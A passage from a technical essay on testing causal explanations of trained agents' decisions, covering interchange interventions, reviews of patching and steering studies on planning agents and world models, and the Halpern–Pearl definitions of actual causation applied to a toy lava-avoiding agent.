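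With more variables, a trial can be both natural and informative. For example, a variable $z_3$ could represent the goal's side. The base could then be a clear floor with boots on and the goal on the left, and the source could be lava without boots and the goal on the right. Copying the difference gives the state for lava without boots and with the goal on the left, which is a real situation but neither the base nor the source. An experimenter can look for such pairs by choosing combinations of values that some third situation produces.

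Grant, Han, Tartaglini and Potts studied states of this kind in 2025 under the name "divergent representations". *Parasite Features* summarises their distinction between harmless and pernicious divergences. A divergence is harmless when it lies in the null space, where it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious when it activates something that is inactive in the network's ordinary computation. The divergence is harmless for the first actor in the table, because that actor uses only the difference between the records, and the patched states are unusual only in their sum. The sum does affect the other two actors. Patching the idle unit $q$ in the earlier example caused a pernicious divergence, because it set $q$ to 0.5 or −0.5 when $q$ is always 0 in ordinary runs.

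For a trained agent, the experimenter can record many latent states from ordinary play and compare each patched state's distance from the nearest recorded state with the usual distance between neighbouring recorded states. The experimenter can then report the score separately for patched states inside and outside the usual range. If the score is high inside the range and low outside it, that is weak evidence against the account. A high score that comes only from outside the range is weak evidence for the account.

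A patch can produce a natural state and still give a misleading result. The steering direction in a parasitic patch may be one the agent regularly uses for other purposes, so the patch can lead to a state the agent does visit, just not from that situation. The agent that turns at lava through its machinery for walls would pass the distance check, so one has to combine that check with the removal test.

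### The right variable with the wrong name

Suppose the direction passes all of these checks, and copying it from the lava case into the clear-floor case makes the agent turn. The direction then changes the move in the way $D$ should. This doesn't show that the direction is a forecast of death, because "death" is only a label in the account, and replacing it with "low value" throughout leaves the score exactly the same.

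In Li and colleagues' logic experiment, a site that carried only one comparison scored about 0.78 when tested as if it carried the full answer. In the addition experiments of *Parasite Features*, the same input property, whether the sum carries a one, could be used to shift the model's answer by amounts other than 10. The label "carry" therefore described the map's training target, which was set independently of the model.

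To test which name fits the direction, we need source situations in which the candidate properties differ. The base can be the same in every test, with clear floor and no boots. The table gives the predicted move after the swap under each of five readings of the direction, where 1 means a turn.

| Source | "Forward means death" | "Forward has low value" | "Red tile ahead" | "Lava and no boots" | "Turn now" |
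|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, no boots | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lava, boots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Puddle (reward −1, agent survives) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 if the agent avoids it |
| Harmless red carpet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff (fatal, grey) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A test with only the first two rows can rule out the red tile but cannot distinguish the other four readings. Three more sources are enough to isolate death. The puddle separates death from low value, the cliff from "lava and no boots", and the wall from a mere decision to turn. The carpet is a useful second check on colour, because an agent might have learned about boots and still respond to red.

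These predictions assume that the agent knows the relevant facts. If its world model has never learned that cliffs are fatal, a direction that represents death will not respond to the cliff, and the result would wrongly favour "lava and no boots". To check for this, the experimenter can roll the world model one step forward from the cliff's edge and see whether the continue predictor predicts that the episode will end. Only cliffs that pass this check should be used as sources. The reward predictor allows the same check for the puddle.

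Even then the name could be wrong, because the experimenter chose which rival readings to test. "Forward means death" and "forward ends the episode" predict the same result in every row of the table. Separating them requires a harmless event that also ends the episode, such as an exit door that gives no reward. If copying the direction from a run with the door ahead makes the agent turn, "the episode ends" is the better name. If every training episode ended in either a goal or a death, the agent may have had no reason to represent the difference.

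These sources are rare in ordinary play, so the experimenter has to add them deliberately. Asiaee's weighting scheme corrects the average for this oversampling, and no trial counts more than double if at least half of the interventions come from the stated mix. But an average can hide a failure at a rare source such as the cliff, so the experimenter should report results for each kind of source separately.

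## What intervention studies of trained agents have shown

The toy agent passes or fails these tests because of how we built it. The evidence on trained agents comes from a handful of recent studies, and four questions help in judging them. Did the experimenters write down an account of why the agent acted before they intervened? Did they copy an internal value from another run, or push the state in a direction they chose? Did they measure what the agent did? Did they score the account against a rival?

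A literature search found no study that does all four for a world-model agent and reports an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), though it may have missed work that uses other terms. The closest studies each leave out a different part.

### Agents that seem to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8-by-8 grid. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one wrong move can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban well but was not given a world model. The network has three recurrent layers and runs three rounds of computation before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, so researchers know where to look for information about a given square.

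Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks of this type play better when they get extra computation before moving. That suggests planning, but a complicated learned heuristic could also benefit from it.

Bush and colleagues proposed in advance that the network stores two records for each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either record can also be "never". Linear probes decoded both records from the network's state far better than probes given only the board. When the experimenters made the player stand still for five steps, the records predicted its later actions better.

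The experimenters then tried to change the player's plan by adding vectors to its internal state, a technique called steering. They built 25 levels in which the player can take a short or a long path, and 25 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. They rotated and mirrored these to get 200 levels of each type. Without intervention, the player takes the short route. To steer it onto the long one, they added the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the player then solved the level the long way. As a control, they repeated it with random vectors of similar length.

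| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on the player's path. In layer 3, the five random trials had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of them must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. Perhaps a large disturbance on the short path is sometimes enough to make the player avoid it. The box result in layer 3, 80.6% against 4.1%, is much stronger evidence that the content of the vector matters.

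This experiment measures actions over a whole episode, which few others do. But the vectors come from a probe's weights, and the network may never produce the resulting states by itself. An interchange version would need a source level where the player takes the long way without intervention, for example because a wall blocks the short one. Copying all the activations for the blocked squares would also copy the network's representation of the wall, so the experimenter would have to copy only the directions that represent the plan.

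The experiment also does not rule out a simpler explanation. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them guide its actions. The steering tests the last condition. For evaluation, they give examples in which the player seems to drop a route after finding it blocked. A player that avoided squares marked "never" and otherwise headed for the nearest unfinished job would also take the long way, because the experimenters renewed the marks on the short route at every step. They compared their vectors with random ones but did not measure how well this simpler explanation predicts the player's behavior.

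They also saved a copy of the network after every million training steps, up to 50 million. Copies with more legible records gained more from the five extra steps of waiting. This fits their account, though many abilities improve together during training.

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find evidence of look-ahead in the chess network Leela. Bush and colleagues point out that this work did not investigate a wider capacity to plan.

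*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) contains a sharper test of whether later steps affect the present one. The paper examines three networks that build routes one city at a time for the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Two of them, AM and POMO, do most of their computation before the route begins and tend to sweep around the map in a fixed direction, anticlockwise for AM and clockwise for POMO. The third, LEHD, does most of its computation at each step, and linear probes could decode several of its future choices from its representations of unvisited cities.

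To test whether LEHD uses this information, they took the two cities it rated highest for the next stop, $a$ and $a'$. They forced it to choose $a'$, let it continue, and noted which cities it visited two to five steps later. Then they returned to the original decision and strengthened the representations of those later cities, but left the representations of $a$ and $a'$ unchanged. If LEHD chooses its next stop partly because of where it will go afterwards, strengthening the later cities should raise its preference for $a'$.

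For a city with representation $r$ and a probe with weights $W$, the edit was

$$r' = r + \alpha\,\frac{W^{\top}}{\lVert W\rVert^2}, \qquad \alpha = 5.$$

This raises the probe's score for the city by exactly 5, which multiplies the probe's odds for that city by about 148. The controls used random directions of the same length, or future steps drawn at random from outside the chosen range. Askari and colleagues conclude that LEHD's representations of future cities play a role in its decisions.

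A network that weighed only the next step would have no obvious reason to produce the specific result predicted here. But the edit is again a constructed vector, and one this large may put LEHD in states it never reaches on its own. The measure was the change in preference between $a$ and $a'$, so an edit could count as having an effect even if LEHD still chose the same city.

They also patched the start city, to which the route must return, by replacing its representation with that of a city already visited. They chose the replacement to change the angle from the current position, the distance, or both. Varying the two separately is a good way to distinguish between rival interpretations of the same site. But LEHD computes these representations only one layer after the input, and the copied value comes from another city in the same problem. The patch is therefore close to changing the solver's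 input so that the trip ends in a different city, and it provides limited evidence about the solver's internal computation.

### Editing what a world model predicts

World models also let an experimenter change the internal state once, run the model without observations, and check whether its predictions follow the intended course. Liu and Chen (2026) did this in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, using a world model of two discs that move and collide in a box. Chen and Liu later used the same model.

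The main model's training data included pairs of trajectories that were identical up to some moment and then differed in one velocity component of one disc. To build the edit, Liu and Chen did the following:

1. They ran the model on both members of 1,024 such pairs and subtracted one state from the other at the moment of the change.
2. They found the few directions that account for most of these differences.
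3. They fitted a linear map that predicts how far to move along each direction from the positions and velocities of the discs and the requested change in velocity.
4. In a new case, they applied the predicted change once and let the model run for 12 steps without correction.

They set the success criteria in advance and tried eight numbers of directions between 1 and 32. Four was the smallest number that passed in at least two of three trained copies of the model. They then froze the method and tested it on three newly trained copies. Two passed in full. The third passed in cases with collisions but not in cases without them, where only 71.1% of its runs met all the criteria. Random changes of the same size passed in none of the three, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or the wrong moment also failed to produce the intended course.

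The model's state has 192 numbers, but the requested changes cover only four quantities, two velocity components for each of two discs, so I would not have expected many fewer than four directions to suffice. Liu and Chen caution that the result does not mean the state is really four-dimensional, and they attach no meaning to individual directions.

One version of their edit is a true interchange. They copied only the state's component in the chosen directions from the run with the altered velocity, instead of predicting the change. DAS performs the same swap, except that it finds the directions by gradient descent rather than from differences between runs. This version also needed four directions. The experiment shows that a small part of a world model's state can contain a change with a known meaning, and that the model's own dynamics will carry that change forward.

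When Liu and Chen changed a disc's position instead of its velocity, the edit did not do clearly better than its controls, which included random changes and edits to the wrong disc. Checking only whether the predictions improved would have missed this failure. A lava experiment could fail in the same way if a patch meant to remove the forecast of death worked no better than one meant to remove something harmless.

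Liu and Chen studied a world model that had no actor, and they set every action to zero. They took the correct answers from the simulator rather than from a rival account. If we treat the simulator's physics as the account, their work tests whether the rest of the world model uses a part of the state as velocity. It does not test why an agent chooses a move.

Chen and Liu followed the edit after it entered the state. The change that left its original four directions in one step did not return to them. After 12 steps, only 1.4–10.6% of it lay there. The directions could still be tracked. If $J_k$ is the matrix that describes how a small change in the state at step $k$ affects the state at the next step, and $U$ holds the original directions, then

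$$U_k = J_{k-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\,U$$

gives the directions to which the model's dynamics carry them. After 12 steps, these contained 87.8–98.3% of the change. Chen and Liu also restarted the model with only the change that the matrices predicted, and it kept a substantial part of the intended effect. The pattern recurred in a different kind of recurrent network, an LSTM with 384 numbers in its state, for which they used six directions.

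For an agent with a recurrent memory, this suggests a way to follow a variable from one step to the next with less computation than fitting a new rotation each time. But the matrices are exact only for small changes. When Chen and Liu applied the full-size edit, a prediction from the unedited state alone had substantial errors. In two of three copies of the model, the state's effect on later predictions also changed noticeably along the path from the unedited to the edited state.

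Yao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing three world models in Crafter, CoinRun and Cartpole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. The models were DreamerV3, STORM, which predicts with a transformer, and DIAMOND, which generates each new image by diffusion, a process that gradually removes noise. Each model first predicted four steps without observations. The experimenters then copied in a value computed from the real image, as in the DreamerV3 test described earlier, and let the model run for eight more steps.

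This is a true interchange, with the imagined run as the base and the run that received the real image as the source. In all nine combinations of model and task, copying made predictions over the next eight steps more accurate than those of the unedited model.

Yao and colleagues also tested ten editors, one of them adapted from DAS, that work out the correction from training data without access to the real observation. The table shows the average gain over the eight later steps, in percentage points of each task's own quality measure, so the figures are comparable only within a task.

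| Model | Task | Copied value | Best of ten editors | DAS-based editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 10.76 | 0.31 | −0.07 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 9.01 | 0.32 | −0.14 |
| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 4.14 | 2.25 | −0.23 |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 1.24 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 0.92 | 3.22 | 0.44 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 1.20 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| STORM | Crafter | 3.62 | 2.06 | 0.09 |
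| STORM | Cartpole | 8.90 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 3.35 | 0.44 | −0.03 |

The copied value beat the best editor in eight of the nine cases, even though the best editor was chosen by its results on the test data, which favours the editors. Many of the editors' gains are too small to distinguish from zero.

The weak DAS results are not evidence against DAS as a test. An interchange would copy the source value, but the editor had to guess it from at most 36 training events per task, and a bad guess would produce a bad result even if the subspace were right. Yao and colleagues found signs of overfitting across the ten editors. In 68 of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, the gain was smaller on the test data than on the validation data, and in 25 the edit helped on the validation data but did harm on the test data.

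They also tested whether an editor's changes were the wrong size or in the wrong direction, by shrinking the copied correction to the same length as the editor's change. For one editor, on DIAMOND playing Crafter, the shrunken correction helped little, so the main problem was that the editor's changes were too small. For another, on DreamerV3 playing the same game, the shrunken correction still helped while the editor's own change did harm, so the editor's change was in the wrong direction. A researcher whose patch fails to change a lava agent's behavior could use this comparison to find out why.

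In five of the nine combinations, the benefit of copying shrank as the predictions went further ahead. In one CoinRun example with STORM, copying raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later the accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% for the unedited run.

The component that sustained the effect differed between models. In DreamerV3 it was the recurrent memory. In DIAMOND it was mostly the newest generated image, which the model feeds back in to make the next one. In STORM, restoring either the latest latent code or the stored history weakened the effect but did not remove it entirely. To suppress a forecast of death for several steps, an experimenter would therefore have to patch different components in each model.

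Yao and colleagues trained one of the ten editors on the accuracy of the next four predictions instead of the immediate one. It did better over the eight later steps in five of nine combinations. On DIAMOND playing Cartpole the gain rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points, but on DIAMOND playing CoinRun it fell from 0.39 to −1.17.

All of these results concern what a world model predicts. Yao and colleagues used the same sequence of actions in the edited and unedited runs, so the edits could not change any choice of action. Even a large effect on imagined images would be weak evidence about DreamerV3's next move, because its actor doesn't use those images.

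### Experiments where patching did little

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the language model gpt-oss-20b a text version of a 9-by-9 grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step the model wrote out its reasoning and then chose a one-square move. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction.

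The gap in the title is a quantity. They decoded the model's belief about its position, its key and the door from its activations, and inferred how much it valued each state from the moves it made. The belief-action gap is the expected value the model loses by its actual move, compared with the best single move under that belief:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big].$$

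Here $\hat q$ is the decoded belief, $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows move $a$ from state $s$, and $g$ is the inferred value. In the worked example, the model moves right, worth 2.47 on average, when moving up is worth 3.95, a gap of 1.48. Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 before the model reasoned and 0.268 afterwards, although the decoded beliefs became less precise. But $R$ is calculated from a probe and a fitted value function, so it measures how consistent the move is with those two estimates and cannot show that the belief caused the move.

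The researchers intervened on both the text and the activations. Changing the text had strong effects. When they combined the description of one situation with reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60–0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning and 0.13–0.17 to the move that matched the situation. Adding one sentence that recommended the model's second choice made it switch in 62.5% of cases, even when it was already at least 95% sure of its original move. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

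Changing the activations had a much smaller effect. The experimenters changed them at the last 12 tokens of reasoning before the answer, where they could predict fairly well how settled the model was on a move.

| Change to the activations | Model made the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a vector associated with a move | 3.6% |
| Add a random vector of the same length | 3.6% |
| Copy a small subspace from another run | 0% |
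| Copy all 12 tokens from another run | 20.8% |

The last row shows the best result among the layers tested. The complete copy changed the move in 25.0% of pairs, and in about five of every six of those changes the new move was the one from the source. If the copy had only disrupted the model's choice, the new move would have matched the source about one time in three, since three other moves were available. So those 12 tokens carry some information about which move to make.

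The effects may have been small partly because the experimenters chose the site based on the wrong variable. Their readout predicts how concentrated the model's preference is, regardless of which move it prefers. A site that carried only this information would be easy to decode, and copying it would make the model more or less certain without changing its move.

Timing could also explain much of the result. The median reasoning trace had 1,480 tokens, so the window covered less than 1% of it, and the preferred move had typically stopped changing about halfway through. Replacing the final window leaves all the earlier reasoning, probably including several copies of the decision, for the model to use when it answers.

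Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, report a smaller check on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from an image and a written instruction. They kept the scene fixed and changed the object named in the instruction, for instance from a black bowl to a ramekin. They counted the arm's movement as changed if the difference was larger than 95% of those caused by rewording the instruction without changing its meaning. Although a linear probe could identify the named object perfectly from OpenVLA's internal state, the movement counted as changed in only 6.8% of 600 cases. That is barely more than the 5% that rewording gives by definition.

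The patching test used 100 examples. In each, the layer-16 states from the run with the new instruction replaced those in the run with the old one. The new instruction itself changed 8% of movements, and the patch changed 7%. The patch brought the movement closer to the one for the new instruction in 37% of cases, but on average it left the arm slightly further from that movement, at a distance of 1.34 compared with 1.29 before.

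This test had little chance of succeeding, because an interchange can only transfer a difference that exists between the two unpatched runs, and for most of these pairs the arm did nearly the same thing under both instructions. The unpatched policy violates the account "the arm moves towards the object named in the instruction", so patching cannot show where the account holds. Jin and colleagues call the check preliminary and say it does not prove the controller ignores the information. Another policy they tested, Octo, changed its movement in 42.7% of cases, so the same patch would have more to transfer there.

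A failed patch counts against a claim about a particular site, time step and set of directions, such as "this subspace of layer 16 carries the target that the controller uses". The agent may still use the information from somewhere else, as the toy agent does when patching its death head has no effect. Okcu and colleagues make the same point about their own null result. They add that they know of no steering direction that reliably works on their model, and without one they cannot tell whether the site is unused or the method fails everywhere.

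A null result is more informative when a stronger intervention at the same place succeeds. In Yao and colleagues' control, copying the real activation improved the predictions, so the site could carry a correction and the null result came from the weak editors. For a lava agent, the experimenter could first copy the complete latent state and confirm that the agent makes the source's move. If patching only a subspace then has no effect, we can rule out a broken setup, though the subspace may still be too small or the forecast may exist in two places. Patching both places at once would test the second possibility.

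The number of trials matters too. Jin and colleagues' 8% and 7% are eight and seven examples out of 100. If a patch's true rate of changing the move were 3%, 100 trials would show no changes about 5% of the time.

### The experiment still to be done

The table sets the studies against the four questions. The entries for Askari and colleagues refer to their steering experiment.

| Study | Account stated beforehand | Value copied from another run | Action measured | Rivals scored |
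|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Two records per square | No | Yes | Random vectors only |
| Askari and colleagues | Later stops affect the next one | No | Preference between two stops | Random vectors and time steps |
| Liu and Chen | Physics of the simulator | In one version | No | Random and misdirected edits |
| Yao and colleagues | None | Yes | No | Ten editors, no rival account |
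| Okcu and colleagues | None for the patched site | Yes | Yes | Random vector, for steering only |
| Jin and colleagues | The named object directs the arm | Yes | Yes | None |

The studies that measure actions work on agents without a separate world model, and those that patch world models don't let an agent choose actions. The two approaches would not be hard to combine. Yao and colleagues already used a trained DreamerV3 actor to play the Crafter episodes from which they took their test cases. Crafter's map includes lava, which kills the player on contact.

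To test the sentence about lava in Crafter, an experimenter would patch the encoder's code and let the actor choose after each patch instead of replaying recorded actions. The source could be the same scene with ordinary ground in place of the lava. The experimenter would score the prediction account and the reflex account on the same pairs. Zombies can also kill the player, so the experimenter could use them to check whether the patched site represents death or only lava.

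## From a tested model to the reason for one decision

If the Crafter experiment favoured the prediction account, we would know how the agent generally behaves near lava, but the onlooker's sentence is about one turn. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes type causality, which concerns general patterns, from actual causality, which concerns particular events. The general claim "smoking causes lung cancer" can be true while the particular claim "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year" is false, for instance if asbestos caused his cancer. Similarly, forecasts of death may usually make an agent turn even if something else caused this particular turn.

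Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about networks by the evidence they need. Observing a network supports claims about correlation, and intervening on it supports claims about the intervention's average effect. To support a claim about what would have happened in one particular run, one has to infer the unrecorded factors that produced the run, make the change, and rerun the model with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues class interchange interventions as evidence about average effects because these interventions test a pattern across pairs of inputs. In their view, ordinary patching makes the change but lacks the model needed for the other two steps.

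When the experimenter has recorded the agent's run, those two steps are mostly record-keeping, because the move depends only on the agent's weights, its memory, the current image and its random draws, all of which the experimenter can save.

The reason for one decision can depend on a random draw. Suppose the actor turns whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below its probability of turning. With the forecast of death that probability is 0.98, and copying in a "no death" value lowers it to 0.02, so the forecast has a large effect on average. But if the number on this occasion was 0.01, the agent would have turned either way, and the forecast made no difference. This is true of about one in 50 turns made with the forecast of death ($0.02/0.98$), and the experimenter needs the stored draw to know which ones.

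### A test for a single decision

The test uses the same copying procedure as before, but the base is always the saved run.

1. Restore the agent to the moment before the turn, with the same memory, image and random draws.
2. Read $D$ on that run by translating the site's value with the alignment. If $D = 0$, the onlooker's sentence is false of this turn, however well the account did elsewhere.
3. Collect many sources with $D = 0$, such as clear floor, lava with boots on, and scenes from other maps. Copy the site's value from each of them into the saved run, one at a time.
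4. Count how often the agent walks on instead of turning.
5. Repeat with sources that have $D = 1$. The agent should still turn.

The experiment needs more than one source, because many internal values translate to $D = 0$ and the site may carry other information along with each of them. In the toy agent, the decision to explain is the turn at lava without boots, and there are three kinds of source with $D = 0$. Patching the direction $z_1 - z_2$ changes the move with all three, and patching the death head changes it with none. Patching $z_1$ changes it with every kind except lava with boots, which shows that $z_1$ records only lava. The experimenter should therefore report how many sources changed the move for each kind as well as in total. If all of 40 randomly chosen sources make the agent walk on, we can be 95% confident that at least 93% of such sources would.

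This local test can't replace the general one. Copying the toy agent's whole latent state also changes the move with all three sources, and nobody could tell from one decision alone whether the copied value meant "no death" or "walk on". The source labels come from the account and the alignment, which the experimenter must first test on many pairs.

People often explain a decision as a chain, such as "the agent saw lava, so it predicted death, so it turned." Testing each link separately does not show that the first event caused the last. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) gives the example of a hiker who ducks a rolling boulder and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder did not save the hiker. Similarly, someone who has found that the agent's image code changes the forecast, and that the forecast changes the move, still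 has to test whether the image code changes the move.

A high IIA does not guarantee that the local test passes. Let $G$ now be 1 if the goal lies to one side of the agent and 0 if it lies straight ahead, and suppose that the agent turns if $D = 1$ or $G = 1$. An experimenter who has overlooked the goal tests the account $T = D$. The goal lies to the side in one base out of 20, and half of the sources have $D = 1$. When the goal is straight ahead, every trial matches. When it is to the side, the agent turns whatever the experimenter copies, so only the trials with $D = 1$ in the source match. The IIA is

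$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 97.5\%.$$

Yet for any decision made with the goal to the side, the local count is zero.

Early work on causal abstraction dealt with uneven results by looking for the largest set of inputs on which an account held perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues found this too rigid, because a single failed intervention counts as total failure. Their method scores pairs of inputs. If the experimenter scores the two directions of copying separately, the local count can be read from the row for one base and the columns for sources with $D = 0$.

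Correcting the account raises the IIA but does not support the onlooker's sentence. The corrected account, "$T = 1$ if $D = 1$ or $G = 1$", matches the agent in every trial, including those in which removing the forecast changes nothing. It also implies that this turn would have happened without the forecast.

### When the agent had two sufficient reasons

The local test is a version of the but-for test that lawyers use, which asks whether the effect would have happened without the cause. When the agent is at lava without boots and the goal is to the side, $D = 1$ and $G = 1$. If we set only $D$ to 0, the agent still turns because of the goal, and if we set only $G$ to 0, it still turns because of the forecast. By the but-for test, neither is a cause. But if we set both to 0, the agent walks on, so together they produced the turn. Mueller warns that experiments that change one component at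 a time systematically miss causes of this kind.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. All three versions require that the cause and the effect both happened and that the cause contain nothing superfluous. The versions differ in what else we may change while testing the cause.

The 2001 and 2005 versions allow us to set other variables to values they did not have. With $G$ set to 0, the turn depends on $D$, so $D = 1$ is a cause, and by the same argument so is $G = 1$. Both versions also require that $D = 1$ be enough to produce the turn when $G$ is 0. This requirement excludes a forecast that the agent never uses, because an agent that turned only for the goal would walk on once $G$ was 0, whatever the value of $D$. The 2005 version made the requirement stricter because, under the 2001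 version, loading a gun could count as a cause of a death even though nobody fired that gun.

In the 2015 version, we may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. An event $X = x$ satisfies the central condition for causing an outcome $\varphi$, in a model $M$ and a situation $u$, if there is another value $x'$ and a set of variables $W$, with actual values $w$, such that

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\ \neg\varphi.$$

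In words, if we set $X$ to $x'$ and hold $W$ at $w$ in this situation, $\varphi$ (here, the turn) does not happen. $D = 1$ fails this condition by itself because $G$ is actually 1, and holding it there keeps the agent turning even if we change $D$. The cause is the pair $D = 1$ and $G = 1$, and $D = 1$ is only part of it. Halpern gives the same analysis of a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. He remarks that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in this version of the definition.

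| Test | Forecast of death ($D = 1$) | Goal to the side ($G = 1$) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Not a cause | Not a cause | The turn depends on the pair |
| 2001 and 2005 versions | Cause | Cause | Not a cause, because one is enough |
| 2015 version | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | Cause |

When only one of the two conditions holds, these definitions agree. If the goal is straight ahead and the agent turns at the lava, $D = 1$ is a but-for cause, and Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause in all three versions.

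### When one reason switches off the other

An agent with different wiring can make exactly the same moves. Suppose a unit $R$ steers the agent towards a goal at its side ($G = 1$), but only when the agent forecasts no danger ($D = 0$). The agent turns if $D = 1$ or $R = 1$. At the lava, the forecast switches $R$ off, so the goal plays no part in the turn. If the experimenter removes the forecast, $R$ switches on and the agent still turns.

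The but-for test again finds no single cause, but the 2015 version does. In the recorded run $R$ was 0, and if we set $D$ to 0 while holding $R$ at 0, the agent walks on. So $D = 1$ is a cause, and $G = 1$ is not part of any cause. Philosophers call this preemption. Mueller notes that researchers have found it in language models, where backup components take over once an experimenter disables the usual ones.

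Four interventions on the saved run distinguish these possibilities. In the last column, the experimenter removes the forecast and holds any input the actor receives about the goal at its recorded value.

| How the agent works | Set $D$ to 0 | Set $G$ to 0 | Set both to 0 | Set $D$ to 0, hold the goal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns only for the forecast | Walks on | Turns | Walks on | Walks on |
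| Turns for either | Turns | Turns | Walks on | Turns |
| Turns only for the goal | Turns | Walks on | Walks on | Turns |
| Forecast switches off the goal signal | Turns | Turns | Walks on | Walks on |

An experimenter may not know that the goal matters, but a local count of zero on a run where $D$ is 1 is a reason to look for a second cause. Mueller recommends injecting a value where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. Here, the experimenter can take the same scene with the lava gone and the goal straight ahead, and copy in the forecast from the saved run. If the agent turns, the forecast alone is sufficient to make it turn, although removing it from the original scene changed nothing. To find causes that nobody has guessed, Mueller suggests a greedy search over sets of components, since testing every set would take too long.

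Action probabilities can also reveal the second cause. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no case in a large language model in which several components were fully redundant at the same moment. Usually their effects add up, so each one makes a measurable difference. Suppose the log-odds of turning are $8(D + G - 0.5)$. With both conditions present they are 12, and the agent is almost certain to turn. Removing the forecast lowers them to 4, which still gives a 98% chance of turning. The action hardly ever changes, but the drop in log-odds shows that the forecast was contributing.

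### Which definition suits an agent

An operator can use the but-for test to find out whether suppressing the forecast would have changed this move. Halpern's 2015 version is better for explaining the move, because the but-for test misses the forecast whenever the agent would have turned for the goal anyway. Under the 2015 version, the forecast is a cause if it was the only reason for the turn or had switched the goal signal off, and only part of a cause if the goal was also a reason to turn. In that last, overdetermined case, the 2015 version supports an explanation that a person can understand: "It turned because it predicted death and because the goal lay to the side, and either would have been enough." Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, "it turned because it predicted death" would be true on its own, and a listener would probably conclude that the agent would otherwise have walked into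 the lava.

The second part of *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) defines an explanation, roughly, as a fact that the listener is unsure of and that would be an actual cause if it were true. An onlooker who can see the lava learns nothing from hearing that there was lava. The onlooker can't see whether the agent was forecasting death, or whether it was also moving aside to reach the goal.

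The 2015 version is also easier to check, because each held variable has only one permitted value. In an account with five yes-or-no variables, each variable can belong to the candidate cause, stay at its actual value, or follow its rule, which gives $3^5 - 2^5 = 211$ combinations to try. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) automated this search for networks with yes-or-no inputs and handled up to 28 variables, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ combinations. The causes it finds are input features, such as a loan applicant's income, not internal states. Still, 68.7% of the test cases had more than one minimal cause, so reporting only the first cause found will often give an incomplete explanation.

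The chief weakness of all three versions is that the verdict depends on which variables the model contains. Halpern and Pearl state in *Causes and Explanations* that a causal claim holds only relative to a particular model, and that two closely related models can give opposite answers. In the forest fire, Halpern shows that adding one variable for "match dropped without lightning" makes the lightning a full cause and removes the match from the explanation. Adding $R$ to the lava account likewise removes the goal from the explanation. Someone telling a story about a fire may choose variables to suit the purpose, but in a network $R$ needs its own alignment that passes interchange interventions, so the experimenter can test whether the forecast really switches off the goal signal.

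Other researchers have looked for the causes of single actions in simpler agents. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) traced the actions of small simulated agents with evolved networks back in time to their causes. How internal those causes were varied with the agents' sensors and the difficulty of the task. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) starts from the computation that solves for an agent's policy and turns it into a causal graph. A trained world-model agent has no such graph at the level of "lava" and "death", so the alignment has to come first. Longer sequences add another problem, because even the 2015 version can pick out counterintuitive causes, as *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shows in cases with several agents.

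### What wording the evidence supports

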